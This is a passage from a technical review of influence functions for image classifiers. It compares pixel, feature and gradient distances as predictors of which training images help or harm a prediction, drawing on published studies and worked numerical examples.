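A ship and a dog on similar backgrounds could easily be close in pixel distance, but the ship has no effect because the network gives neither image any real probability of belonging to the other's class. The harmful images come from another class to which the network thinks the test image might belong, which would account for the horses. These patterns hold when H⁻¹ is left out of the formula, and including it allows exceptions.

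The CIFAR-10 plot has some of the same limits as the dog and fish plots. It shows one test image, and Yeh and colleagues report no coefficient for it.

Brinkman and Larsson Hörkén (2018), two master's students at Chalmers University of Technology, did calculate coefficients, and they trained every layer of their network. For *Finding Influential Examples in Deep Learning Models*, they started from Koh and Liang's code and trained a small network of 2,616 parameters on 5,500 MNIST digits. Their two test images were both 6s, one of which the network mistook for a 2. For each test image, they took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence, half from each end of the ranking. They left out each of these training images in turn, trained the finished network for another 30,000 steps, and recorded the change in test loss.

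The correlation between this measured influence and pixel similarity was 0.032 for the misclassified 6 and 0.095 for the other. With 500 points, chance typically produces correlations of about 0.04, so the first is indistinguishable from zero and the second is barely above it.

These figures suggest that pixel similarity is a poor guide to influence in a fully trained network, but they are weaker evidence than they look, because a correlation that keeps the sign of the influence can be near zero even when distance matters a great deal. In an idealised version of the dog and fish SVM, with equal numbers of fish and dogs at every distance, the helpful fish and harmful dogs would cancel out, and the correlation would be zero even though distance determined the size of every score. A fairer test would calculate the correlation separately for training images of the test image's class and for the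 rest. Brinkman and Larsson Hörkén's scatter plots hint at a difference between these groups. For the correctly classified 6, other 6s were closer in pixels than most of the 500 images and had slightly higher influence.

They also kept only the 500 most influential images, which leaves out the thousands with little influence that are needed to show whether distant images generally have none. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two images, which ignores overall brightness, instead of by Euclidean distance. Their stated definition gives helpful images negative scores, but they discuss the positive scores of 6s as if these images supported the correct answer, so the size of the coefficients is more informative than their sign.

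For larger and more recent networks, the evidence consists mainly of example pictures. Zhu and Cangelosi show the most helpful and most harmful training images for ResNet50, a 50-layer network, on photographs of flowers, and for ViT-B/16, which uses the transformer design common in language models, on photographs of food. The most helpful images for a samosa were other samosas, similar in shape, colour and the way they lay on the plate. They describe no examples like Koh and Liang's helpful dogs, although such images could easily rank just below the few they show. They don't measure pixel distance, and we can't infer it from visual resemblance, because two samosas that look alike to a person can be far apart in pixels if one lies a few centimetres further to the left.

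## Which distance follows influence best: pixels, learned features or gradients

The distance between two images can be measured between their pixels, the features a network computes from them, or the loss gradients they produce. Gradient distance follows influence best, because the influence score is an inner product of gradients. Learned features usually come second and pixels last, though the gap between features and pixels depends heavily on the data. Even when distance is measured between gradients, the nearest training image isn't always the most influential.

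### Influence as an inner product of rescaled gradients

In the influence formula, H⁻¹ stands between two gradients, and we can split it equally between them. If H curves upwards in every direction, H⁻¹ has a square root, written H^(−1/2), which gives H⁻¹ when multiplied by itself. Let

u(z) = H^(−1/2) ∇L(z, θ̂)

Then

I(z, z_test) = −u(z) · u(z_test)

A training image therefore helps when its rescaled gradient u(z) points in broadly the same direction as the test image's. In neural networks, H can fail to meet this condition, as *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) points out, but damping restores it.

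Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, use a compressed version of u(z), which they call an influence embedding, to group a model's mistakes by cause. They prove that two test images with nearby embeddings receive similar influence from the training set as a whole. But a training image near the test image in this space doesn't necessarily have the most influence on it. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

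‖u(z) − u(z_test)‖² = ‖u(z)‖² + ‖u(z_test)‖² + 2 I(z, z_test)

The nearest image is the most helpful one only if the training images' rescaled gradients all have about the same length. Otherwise, a training image can be very helpful simply because its gradient is long.

The four training points from the worked example on logistic regression show the difference:

| Point | Pixel distance | Distance between u(z) and u(z_test) | Cosine of the angle between them | Length of u(z) | Score |
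|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.997 | 0.43 | −0.26 |
| B | 1.80 | 6.10 | 0.83 | 6.59 | −3.27 |
| C | 3.20 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.84 | −0.50 |
| D | 2.00 | 1.07 | −0.60 | 0.60 | +0.21 |

C belongs to the other class and is the furthest from the test point in pixels, but its rescaled gradient is among the closest. Gradient distance therefore finds a helpful point that pixel distance misses, but it still misses B, the most helpful point. The model fits B badly, which makes B's rescaled gradient 15 times as long as A's and puts B furthest from the test point in gradient distance.

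Some methods leave out the Hessian and compare the gradients directly. *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* (2024) replaces H⁻¹ with the identity matrix, which leaves the inner product of the two gradients, partly because estimates of the inverse can be numerically unstable. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) finds wrong labels by using the same kind of inner product to measure similarity between images. *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* also lists the gradient cosine, which divides the inner product by the lengths of both gradients. On the four points, a cosine would rank A above B, so ignoring gradient length can change which training point comes first.

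### What feature distance captures

The gradient for a network's last layer contains each of an image's class errors multiplied by each of its features. The inner product of two images' gradients is therefore the inner product of their errors times the inner product of their features, as Wang and colleagues also show. This is the same product used earlier for the dog, horse and ship.

Dividing by the lengths gives a similar rule for the cosines:

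gradient cosine = error cosine × feature cosine

With two classes, the error cosine is +1 if the labels match and −1 if they differ, so the feature cosine determines the gradient cosine except for its sign.

With more classes, the error cosine for two images of the same class lies between 0.5 and 1. Let a and a′ be the total probabilities that the network gives to wrong classes for the two images. The errors for the correct class are −a and −a′, which contribute aa′ to the inner product. The errors for the other classes are never negative, so they can't reduce it. Each error list has length at most √2 times a or a′, so the cosine is at least aa′/(2aa′) = 0.5. If the features are never negative, as in Inception, the gradient cosine of two images of the same class is therefore at least half their feature cosine and at most equal to it.

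Within a class, feature similarity is a fairly good guide to the direction of the last-layer gradient, but not to its length, which also depends on how well the network fits the image.

Feature similarity also misses links between classes. Suppose the network gives a test dog and a training deer each a 90% probability of being the correct animal and a 10% probability of being a horse. The dog's errors are −0.1 for "dog" and +0.1 for "horse", and the deer's are −0.1 for "deer" and +0.1 for "horse". The inner product of these errors is +0.01, so without H the deer helps, because training on it lowers the "horse" score for the features that the two animals share. If the network had instead mistaken the deer for a dog, the same shared features could have made the deer harmful.

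The factorisation also leaves out the gradients of all earlier layers and H⁻¹, which can reverse the sign of an image's influence. Influence embeddings can include the earlier layers, so they can use information that the last layer's features lack.

### Testing distances against influence

In *Understanding Classifier Errors by Examining Influential Neighbors* (2015), Kabra, Robie and Branson tested six distances as predictors of influence. They used classifiers of fruit fly behaviour trained by boosting, which adds up the votes of many weak rules. In the fast version of their method, each rule tests whether a single feature is above some threshold. They had 12 data sets of video frames labelled by biologists, one for each behaviour, with 5,000 to 21,000 features per frame.

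Kabra and colleagues measured a training example's influence on a test example by adding the training example to the data once with a positive label and once with a negative one, then comparing the resulting predictions. They did this for 866,400 pairs in each data set. According to the supplement to *Understanding classifier errors by examining influential neighbors*, they separated influence from noise by training ten classifiers for each label, with some randomness in training, and counting a pair as influential if the average score changed by more than twice the combined standard deviation. They also raised the added example's weight to 15% of its class's total to make its effect easier to detect.

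They then checked how well each distance separated influential pairs from the rest, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen influential pair is closer than a randomly chosen pair without influence. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Distance | What it compares | Classifiers needed | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoostBoot | Weighted count of weak rules that disagree on the two examples | 50 | 0.900 |
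| FastBoot | The same, with a larger pool of rules from one classifier | 1 | 0.898 |
| Boosting | The same, with one ordinary classifier | 1 | 0.896 |
| Bootstrap | Differences in the final scores of many classifiers | 500 | 0.846 |
| Normalised L1 | Differences in the input features, each divided by its standard deviation | 0 | 0.723 |
| LDA | Distance along one line chosen to separate the classes | 1 | 0.490 |

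BoostBoot had the best average, but Kabra and colleagues preferred FastBoot, which was 50 times faster and almost as accurate. The three best distances all depend on the rules the classifier has learned, so features it doesn't use don't affect them. The L1 distance treats all features alike, which is probably why it did worse. Its AUC ranged from 0.559 for attempted copulation to 0.896 for one kind of turn. The result for LDA shows that the classifier's output alone isn't enough either, since many unrelated examples can receive the same score.

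For wrongly classified examples, Kabra and colleagues also flipped the labels of the 25 nearest training examples with the opposite label and retrained. Flipping FastBoot neighbours improved the median score more than flipping L1 neighbours for all 12 behaviours. For sideways walking, the improvement was 0.77 with FastBoot, 0.58 with L1 and 0.23 with randomly chosen examples, on a scale where 1 is a confident prediction. For jumping, the improvement was only slightly larger with FastBoot (0.43) than with L1 (0.40). Input distance therefore finds influential examples much better than random choice does, but a distance based on the classifier works better still.

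The result was similar on ImageNet photographs of insects, represented by 4,096 features from a pretrained network. FastBoot was much better than L1 distance in this feature space at finding ladybirds wrongly labelled as leaf beetles. Even with good features, a distance can perform poorly if it ignores how the classifier weights them.

This is good evidence for distances based on the classifier, but Kabra and colleagues' definition of influence probably makes every distance look better than it would for leave-one-out influence. In logistic regression, if the model gives an example a probability p of being positive, adding it with a positive label pushes the parameters one way with strength 1 − p, and adding it with a negative label pushes them the opposite way with strength p. Because the directions are opposite, the difference between the two pushes always has strength 1, so the training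 loss term disappears. In leave-one-out influence, this term can reduce the effect of a very close example almost to zero. The fly data sets also don't test pixel distance.

### How often the nearest neighbour has the predicted label

Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, compared the layers of a network. For each of 1,000 test images, they found the nearest training image using a given layer's features and checked whether the training image's label matched the network's prediction for the test image. They measured distance as one minus the cosine similarity between the two images' feature vectors.

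| Data | Layer | Label matches prediction |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | First layer | 96.2% |
| MNIST | Last layer | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | First layer | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | After the three main blocks | 75.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Last layer | 88.1% |

The closest measure to pixel distance in these figures is distance in the first layer, which differs slightly because the layer has already applied learned filters. On MNIST, early features do well, probably because the digits are centred on a plain background. On CIFAR-10, the nearest neighbour in the first layer has a different label from the prediction about two-thirds of the time.

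For a correctly classified photograph, a neighbour from another class is usually a poor candidate for the most helpful image, because the two images' errors tend to have a negative or very small inner product. There are exceptions, like the deer. Yadav and Chaudhuri's figures therefore suggest that on CIFAR-10 the nearest images by early-layer distance often don't even belong to the right class, while the nearest by last-layer distance usually do.

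However, a matching label does little to identify which image of that class has the most influence, because in a class with thousands of images, every one would match. Yadav and Chaudhuri also removed neighbours and retrained their networks, and this report covers that experiment later, with the other retraining checks.

### Evidence that input distance matters

Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, found that gradients become less similar as images get further apart. They call two images stiff if a small training step on one lowers the loss on both. Suppose the images have gradients g₁ and g₂. A step of size ε on the first image changes the parameters by −εg₁, so the loss on the second changes by about

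−ε g₁ · g₂

A small gradient step on one example lowers the loss on a second example when the inner product of their gradients is positive. Fort and colleagues measured stiffness by the average sign of this product and by the average cosine between the gradients. Neither measure includes the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, or the lengths of the gradients.

They rescaled all images to length 1 and defined the distance between two images as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. This is half the squared Euclidean pixel distance between the rescaled images, so both distances give the same nearest neighbours.

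For pairs of images from the same class, Fort and colleagues plotted stiffness against distance and fitted a straight line. They call the distance where the line reaches zero the dynamical critical length. For example, if the average cosine fell from 0.6 at distance 0.2 to 0.4 at distance 0.4, the line would reach zero at 0.8. Below the critical length, a training step on one image tends to help the other, and around that length the step has no consistent effect.

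The critical length shrank during training on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. It was also shorter with higher learning rates, which mean larger training steps, even when the networks compared had the same training loss. Once the networks began to overfit, learning details that didn't carry over to new images, stiffness eventually fell to zero even between images of the same class. Pixel distance can therefore relate differently to influence in two networks trained on the same images.

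Although the average product is zero at the critical length, individual pairs could still have an effect, some with strongly positive products and others with strongly negative ones. These gradients cover all the layers, and the negative products probably come from the earlier ones, because two images of the same class can't have a negative product in the last layer if the features are never negative.

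He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, studied changes in predictions instead of losses. They made one training step on an image x and compared the change in the prediction at another image x′ with the change at x itself:

S(x, x′) = |change in prediction at x′| / |change in prediction at x|

A network is locally elastic if this ratio falls gradually as x′ moves away from x. He and Su tested this on two artificial data sets whose points lie on folded curves or surfaces. They measured distance along the shape, so two points on opposite sides of a fold could be far apart even if the straight line between them was short. The correlations between the ratio and this distance were −0.97 and −0.92 for neural networks, but only −0.48 and −0.14 for linear networks of the same size.

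He and Su explain the difference using a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. In a linear network, the change at x′ depends on the inner product of the two inputs, which can be large even for points that are far apart. In the ReLU network, the change also depends on the share of units active for both inputs. Distant points tend to activate different units, so a training step on one has less effect on the other.

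An experiment with photographs suggests that pixel distance is a poor guide to influence. After a training step on a photo of a tabby cat, the prediction of ResNet-152, a large network trained on ImageNet, changed 15 times as much for a tiger cat as for a warplane (0.03 against 0.002, measured by the difference between the old and new probabilities). Yet the warplane was closer to the tabby in Euclidean pixel distance, at 511 against 854 for the tiger cat.

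That is a single example. A larger comparison with 50 tabby cats, 25 tiger cats and 25 warplanes found a significantly greater effect on tiger cats (p = 0.0007). But He and Su also report average ratios of 4.4 for tiger cats and 6.6 for warplanes, which seem to suggest the opposite. Their significance test used ranks, so a few very high ratios could explain this, but they don't discuss it.

### Why a trend doesn't determine the ranking

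These results seem compatible with the weak relation between influence and pixel distance in Koh and Liang's Inception model. Koh and Liang trained only the model's top layer, so their classifier was linear in the features, and He and Su's results suggest that the effect of a training step fades least with distance in linear classifiers.

The studies also answer different questions, and the answers can be very different. Fort and colleagues measured how the average gradient cosine changes with distance within a class, while identifying the most influential image means finding the one with the highest score in the whole training set.

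Suppose a class has 5,000 training images, and distance and helpfulness have a correlation of −0.5, which is fairly strong. If both follow a bell curve, the nearest image will be about 3.7 standard deviations closer than average. Its expected helpfulness is only half as far from average, at 1.85 standard deviations above, so about 160 images in the class will be more helpful. With a correlation of −0.97, as on He and Su's artificial curve, only about one image will be more helpful than the nearest one.

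Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets*, allow for such exceptions in their account of local elasticity. They propose that for any point affecting a prediction, some nearer point affects it more. That nearer point can be any possible input, so a real training set may not contain it. They also say that the relevant distance depends on the features the network has learned, so it may be very different from the distance between the raw inputs.

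Gradient length adds more variation because it affects the influence score but not Fort and colleagues' cosine. He and Su similarly say that their inner product of gradients reliably decreases with distance only if the gradients have similar lengths. They suggest that normalising the data may help make the lengths similar.

### Using feature neighbours to search for influential examples

A rough relation between distance and influence can still save a lot of computation. In *FASTIF*, Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020) calculated influence scores only for the training examples nearest to each test example, measured by Euclidean distance between final-layer features. Their model was BERT, a language model, which they trained to judge how pairs of sentences relate.

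They checked how many of the most influential examples were among these neighbours, ranking influence by absolute value over the full training set of more than 390,000 examples:

| Neighbours kept | Most influential examples found | Expected from a random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Nearly 60% | About 15% |
| 5,000 | About 20% | About 1.5% |

The 5,000 nearest neighbours contain about 13 times as many of the most influential examples as 5,000 random ones would, but they miss about four in five. As in the calculation above, closeness makes high influence much more likely but doesn't pick out the top examples.

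Guo and colleagues reduced the time for one test example from more than two hours to about a minute and a half, but to do so they had to keep only 1,000 neighbours. A smaller set of neighbours can't contain more of the influential examples, so with 1,000 neighbours the search would find at most about 20% of them. The search can quickly find some influential examples, but a user who needs the most influential one can't rely on it.

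When the model's prediction was correct, the search tended to find more of the most harmful examples than of the most helpful ones, and the reverse when the prediction was wrong. All of these figures are for text, so the percentages could be quite different for photographs.

### Similarity measured from changes in the loss

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, measure similarity by changing a trained network's weights slightly, many times, and recording the loss on each image. If the losses on two images tend to rise and fall together, the network probably processes them in similar ways. The loss kernel is the covariance of the two losses:

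K(z, z′) = Cov[L(z, w), L(z′, w)]

The random weights w come from a distribution that favours low training loss and stays close to the trained weights. The constant β sets how strongly it favours low loss, and γ sets how close it stays to the trained weights.

Near a bowl-shaped minimum, this covariance is almost the same as the influence score. For small changes, the loss on an image varies in proportion to its gradient. The changes in the weights have a covariance of about (βnH + γI)⁻¹, where I in this line is the identity matrix. This gives

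K(z, z_test) ≈ ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ (βnH + γI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Up to a constant, this covariance is the influence score with damping and the opposite sign. Dividing it by the standard deviations of the two images' losses gives a correlation, which corresponds to the cosine between the images' rescaled gradients. Away from an ideal minimum, the loss kernel can also capture effects that one gradient and one Hessian do not. Adam and colleagues describe the kernel as a generalisation of the Bayesian influence function, which Kreer and colleagues introduced in 2025 to trace a model's behaviour to its training data.

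Adam and colleagues calculated these correlations for 10,000 ImageNet validation images, using Inception-v1, an earlier network from the same family as Koh and Liang's. The most strongly correlated images often shared colour, texture, shape or content, such as fluffy animals or cluttered rooms. On a larger scale, the correlations followed WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Animals separated from objects, and the animals included groups of dogs, primates and birds.

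This organisation was absent before training and developed from broad categories to finer ones. Pixel distances between the images don't change during training, so they can't explain this development. They may still account for some individual matches, since images with similar colours or layouts can also be close in pixels. Adam and colleagues don't compare their correlations with pixel or feature distance, and the images they used weren't training images. Their results therefore show which images the network treats alike but don't identify the most influential training images.

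## What the most helpful and most harmful training images have in common

The training images that most help a prediction often have unusually large loss gradients, whether or not they look like the test image. Large gradients can also make an image one of the most harmful, but many of the most harmful images look like the test image and have a different label.

### How a dissimilar image can rank first

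The influence score is a product of two lengths and a cosine:

I(z, z_test) = −‖u(z)‖ · ‖u(z_test)‖ · cos(u(z), u(z_test))

Here u(z) is again the loss gradient rescaled by H^(−1/2). The test image's length is the same for every training image, so the ranking depends on each training image's own length times its cosine. Because a cosine can't exceed 1, a training image z₂ is certain to be more helpful than z₁ if

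‖u(z₁)‖ < ‖u(z₂)‖ · cos(u(z₂), u(z_test))

*Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) uses this condition to explain why influence scores often pick out images that seem irrelevant. If z₂ has a long enough gradient, a cosine only slightly above zero is enough to meet the condition.

For example, suppose u(z_test) has length 1 and compare two training images:

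| Training image | Length of u(z) | Cosine with test image | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike | 0.2 | 0.95 | −0.19 |
| Outlier | 5 | 0.10 | −0.50 |

The outlier is more than twice as helpful as the lookalike, although its gradient is almost at right angles to the test image's. The lookalike would only reach −0.20 even if the cosine between its gradient and the test image's were 1. In logistic regression, the training loss term alone can cause such a difference in gradient length.

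With a cosine of −0.10, the outlier's score would be +0.50, so the same training image can be among the most helpful for one test image and among the most harmful for another.

Images with long gradients are often mislabelled or hard to read. A training image's influence on its own loss is −‖u(z)‖², so ranking images by this self-influence ranks them by gradient length. Zhu and Cangelosi ranked the original MNIST training set this way and judged 16 of the top 20 images to be wrongly labelled or ambiguous, including 3s that looked more like 8s.

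### Scores that remove the effect of length

*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) argues that the most influential training examples are often outliers or mislabelled, which makes them poor explanations of a prediction. Giving a training image extra weight ε moves the parameters by −εH⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of its loss, and changes the test loss by about εI. An outlier's influence score I is large because a little extra weight on it changes the whole model a great deal. *RelatIF* therefore limits how much the model may change and looks for the training image that affects the test loss most within that limit.

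One version limits how far the parameters move. If the limit is δ, then |ε| · ‖H⁻¹g‖ can be at most δ, so the largest weight allowed is δ/‖H⁻¹g‖. Multiplying this weight by the influence score and dropping the constant δ gives

I / ‖H⁻¹g‖ = −‖g_test‖ · cos(g_test, H⁻¹g)

The other version limits the expected squared change in the loss across examples in general. For a small parameter change Δ, the loss on any example changes by about its gradient times Δ. The average square of this is ΔᵀFΔ, where F, the Fisher information matrix, averages the products of each gradient with itself, using labels drawn from the model's own probabilities. In logistic regression F is the same as H. Substituting −εH⁻¹g for Δ then gives ε² gᵀH⁻¹g, or ε²‖u(z)‖², so the largest weight allowed is δ/‖u(z)‖ and the score becomes

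I / ‖u(z)‖ = −‖u(z_test)‖ · cos(u(z), u(z_test))

This version ranks training images by the cosine between rescaled gradients. In the example above, the lookalike now scores −0.95 and the outlier −0.10.

An exact copy of the test image with the correct label has a cosine of 1 in the version that limits the loss, so no other image can outrank it. But in the version that limits parameter movement, another image can rank above the copy. In the logistic regression example with four training points, A gets a cosine of 0.88 and an exact copy of the test point gets 0.86, because multiplying by H⁻¹ turns the copy's gradient away from the test gradient.

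The gradient cosine is simpler still, because it leaves out H altogether. If a training step of fixed length δ follows the direction −g, the test loss falls by about

δ · ‖g_test‖ · cos(g, g_test)

so the image with the highest gradient cosine is the one whose direction lowers the test loss fastest.

### Whether the top-ranked image has the right class

Hanawa and colleagues compared these scores on two image datasets (MNIST and CIFAR-10), two text datasets and two tabular datasets, using logistic regression and neural networks. They repeated each experiment ten times. Each time, they trained a model on a random part of the training set, chose 500 test examples and checked whether the top-ranked training example for each one belonged to the class that the model predicted for that test example.

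In a stricter test, they merged the original classes at random into two large ones, trained the model to tell these two apart, and checked whether the top-ranked example came from the test example's original class. This shows whether a score ranks a cat first when the test image is a cat, even though cats and frogs share the label "A".

| Ranking by | Same class | Same original class after merging |
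|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Distance between inputs | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Inner product of gradients | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| RelatIF, loss version | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The influence score did worst in both columns. Hanawa and colleagues found that the examples it selected all had extremely long rescaled gradients, although such examples were rare. On CIFAR-10, the same few images ranked first for many test images, regardless of class.

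The gradient cosine's near-perfect result is not strong evidence that it picks similar images, because the calculation uses each training image's label and the error cosine strongly favours images of the same class. Picking images of the predicted class at random would score 1.000. The merged classes are therefore a better test of similarity, and the gradient cosine still scores highest there, but by a much smaller margin. Distance between inputs does about as well as last-layer distance on that test, perhaps because training on merged classes does little to separate cats from frogs in the network's last layer.

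These averages combine very different kinds of data. The results for images alone show a larger gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10:

| Data and model | Accuracy | Pixel distance | Influence score | RelatIF | Inner product of gradients | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92% | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, small network | 98% | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
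| CIFAR-10, logistic regression | 35% | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 72% | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 89% | 0.26 | not computed | not computed | 0.26 | 0.99 |

Both datasets have ten classes, so a randomly chosen training image would share the test image's class about 10% of the time. For both small networks, the training image ranked most helpful by the influence score shared the test image's class no more often than that.

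The inner product of gradients does worse as models become more accurate. On CIFAR-10, its score falls from 1.00 for a model with 35% accuracy to 0.26 for one with 89% accuracy. The lengths of the gradients probably explain this. A poor model has large errors on most training images, so their gradients have fairly similar lengths. An accurate model has small errors on nearly all of them, so the few it fits badly have much longer gradients than the rest.

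Dividing by length was enough to raise the small MNIST network from 0.09 to 0.82, but length can't explain why RelatIF's matches on CIFAR-10 are barely above chance. RelatIF differs from the gradient cosine only in using the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, so H⁻¹ must be the cause. It shrinks the directions that many training images share and magnifies the rare ones. The shared directions may carry most of the information about class, while the rare ones may be peculiar to single images. Errors in estimating H⁻¹ could also contribute.

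A wrong-class image at the top of the list isn't necessarily an error, since the dog images in Koh and Liang's study could help the network recognise a fish. Hanawa and colleagues designed their class tests to check whether an explanation would seem plausible to a user. The tests don't measure whether removing the chosen image would change the prediction.

### What a normalised score no longer measures

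Dividing by length makes the top image more like the test image, but the score no longer estimates the effect of removing that image. Suppose the lookalike and the outlier from the earlier example belong to a training set of 1,000 images. By the influence formula, removing the lookalike raises the test loss by 0.00019 and removing the outlier raises it by 0.0005. The normalised score ranks the lookalike higher because it measures how much each image benefits the test image relative to how much it changes the model as a whole.

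An image that the model fits almost perfectly can still have a cosine of 0.99 with the test gradient, so in extreme cases the top-ranked image may have almost no effect.

Long gradients also help identify labelling errors, and they can't be ignored when working out which single deletion would change a prediction most. RelatIF and the gradient cosine are better suited to finding training images that affect the test image in particular. One can check whether gradient length is determining the rankings by counting how many test images each training image ranks first for. If a handful of images rank first for test images of many classes, gradient length is probably the reason, and it helps to compare the original list with a normalised one.

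### Why lookalikes with another label are so harmful

Visual resemblance is common at the top of the harmful list, and a simple calculation shows why.

Take the earlier test dog, with probabilities of 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "horse", and suppose that the training set contains an exact copy of it. The errors on the copy depend on its label:

| Label of the copy | Errors (dog, horse) | Inner product with test errors (−0.1, +0.1) |
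|---|---|---|
| Dog | −0.1, +0.1 | +0.02 |
| Horse | +0.9, −0.9 | −0.18 |

The copy labelled "horse" is nine times as harmful as the copy labelled "dog" is helpful. Their gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so H⁻¹ doesn't alter this ratio. For a test image that the network classifies with 99% confidence, the ratio would be 99.

The same should hold approximately for images that the network merely represents in similar ways. If such an image has the test image's label, the network probably fits it well, which keeps its gradient short. If it has another label, its similarity to the test image makes the network get it wrong, so it has a long gradient as well as high similarity. Lookalikes are therefore more likely to top the harmful list than the helpful one.

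A large network can weaken this effect by memorising the lookalike's label. Once the network gives "horse" a high probability for that training image, the image's gradient becomes small, and its influence score at the end of training may be close to zero even if the image did considerable harm earlier. Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that highly influential examples can appear uninfluential at the end of training for reasons like this.

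### TracIn and its opponents

TracIn, the method of Pruthi and colleagues, adds up the fall in test loss at every training step that used an image, so it doesn't depend on the final model alone. For a small step of size η, the fall is approximately η times the inner product of the loss gradients for the training image and the test image. Images with a positive total are called proponents, and those with a negative total are called opponents. In the idealised method, which uses the exact change in loss and trains on one image at a time, the totals for all training images add up to the fall in test loss over the whole of training.

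Repeating every step would take too long, so the practical version uses copies of the parameters saved during training, called checkpoints:

TracIn(z, z_test) = Σ ηᵢ ∇L(z_test, θᵢ) · ∇L(z, θᵢ)

As Barez and colleagues point out, this avoids inverting a matrix but may lose accuracy because it uses only selected checkpoints. On MNIST, Pruthi and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full calculation better than the last one did. Loss gradients are very small once training has converged, so a late checkpoint adds little.

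TracIn is still a sum of inner products, so long gradients affect it too. Pruthi and colleagues noticed that misclassified training examples were strong proponents or opponents of many different test examples, so they removed the misclassified examples from their ImageNet lists before choosing which images to show. The opponents they show are therefore the most harmful only among the training images the network classified correctly.

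### Examples of harmful lookalikes

The published examples come from several scores and networks:

| Test image | Harmful training images | Score and network | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | Castles | TracIn, ResNet-50 | Pruthi and colleagues |
| Boston bull terrier | French bulldogs | TracIn, ResNet-50 | Pruthi and colleagues |
| Wheel | Loupes, spotlights | TracIn, ResNet-50 | Pruthi and colleagues |
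| Chameleon | Agama lizard, broccoli, jackfruit | TracIn, ResNet-50 | Pruthi and colleagues |
| Rhinoceros | Elephants, zebras | Representer values, ResNet-50 | Yeh and colleagues |
| Colt's foot (a yellow flower) | Dandelion, clematis | Influence score, ResNet50 | Zhu and Cangelosi |
| Samosa | Gyoza, apple pie | Influence score, ViT-B/16 | Zhu and Cangelosi |

A person might also confuse most of these images with the test image, or at least group them with it. The broccoli and jackfruit are exceptions, but they may share a colour or texture with the chameleon, which would be enough to make them influential if the network relied on that feature.

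The rhinoceros photograph is weaker evidence about influence scores than the table suggests. The elephants and zebras came from representer values, and Yeh and colleagues report that influence functions returned no useful images for it. For a photograph of three grizzly bears, both methods returned images of similar-looking animals with other labels.

*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) fits the pattern, with harmful 2s that resembled the misclassified 4. But harmful images don't always have a different label from the test image. Koh and Liang found harmful 7s for a 7, and Zhu and Cangelosi found malformed 0s among the harmful images for a handwritten 0. Zhu and Cangelosi also found 5s, which they describe as structurally dissimilar or ambiguous, so some harmful images don't resemble the test image.

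These are selected pictures, usually three to five per test image. They show that lookalikes often appear near the top of lists of the most harmful training images, but we can't determine from them what proportion of test images this happens for.

### The antelopes mistaken for deer

Yeh and colleagues give one example that covers more than one test image. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on Animals with Attributes, a collection of animal photographs, and tested it on 181 antelope images. The network misclassified 15 of them, 12 as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that most lowered the score for "antelope".

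These four images were labeled as other animals, such as zebra or elephant, but also contained antelopes. The network was therefore trained to classify a picture of an elephant beside an antelope as "elephant". Yeh and colleagues conclude that it learned to lower the antelope score when a small antelope appeared with a larger object. They suggest removing such images or allowing more than one label per image.

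This explains why the antelope score was low, but not why the top label was "deer" rather than "zebra" or "elephant". The network also misclassified eight of the 863 antelopes it had trained on, six of them as deer, so the confusion with deer probably has a cause beyond the four images.

Long gradients may also explain why the same four images kept appearing. *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation* (Sui, Wu and Sanner, 2021) reports that representer values often give nearly identical rankings for all test images in the same predicted class. In one CIFAR-10 example, four test images had the same top three training images in the same order. A training image's own loss gradient dominates its representer value, so the small differences between test images hardly affect the ranking.

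If this happened with the antelopes, the four images would rank highly for most test photographs that the network calls deer, including real deer. Yeh and colleagues don't report that comparison. The finding would still be useful for cleaning the data, since the unlabelled antelopes are in it and would explain the long gradients, but it would be weaker evidence of what was particular to those 12 mistakes.

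### Near in appearance and near in pixels

A harmful lookalike can be far from the test image in pixel distance. Suppose the test image shows a white vertical stroke, 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide, on a black background, where white pixels are 1 and black pixels are 0. Moving the stroke two columns to the right changes 40 pixels, which puts the new image at a distance of √40 ≈ 6.3 from the original. An all-black image differs from the original in only 20 pixels, so it is closer, at √20 ≈ 4.5, even though it has no stroke.

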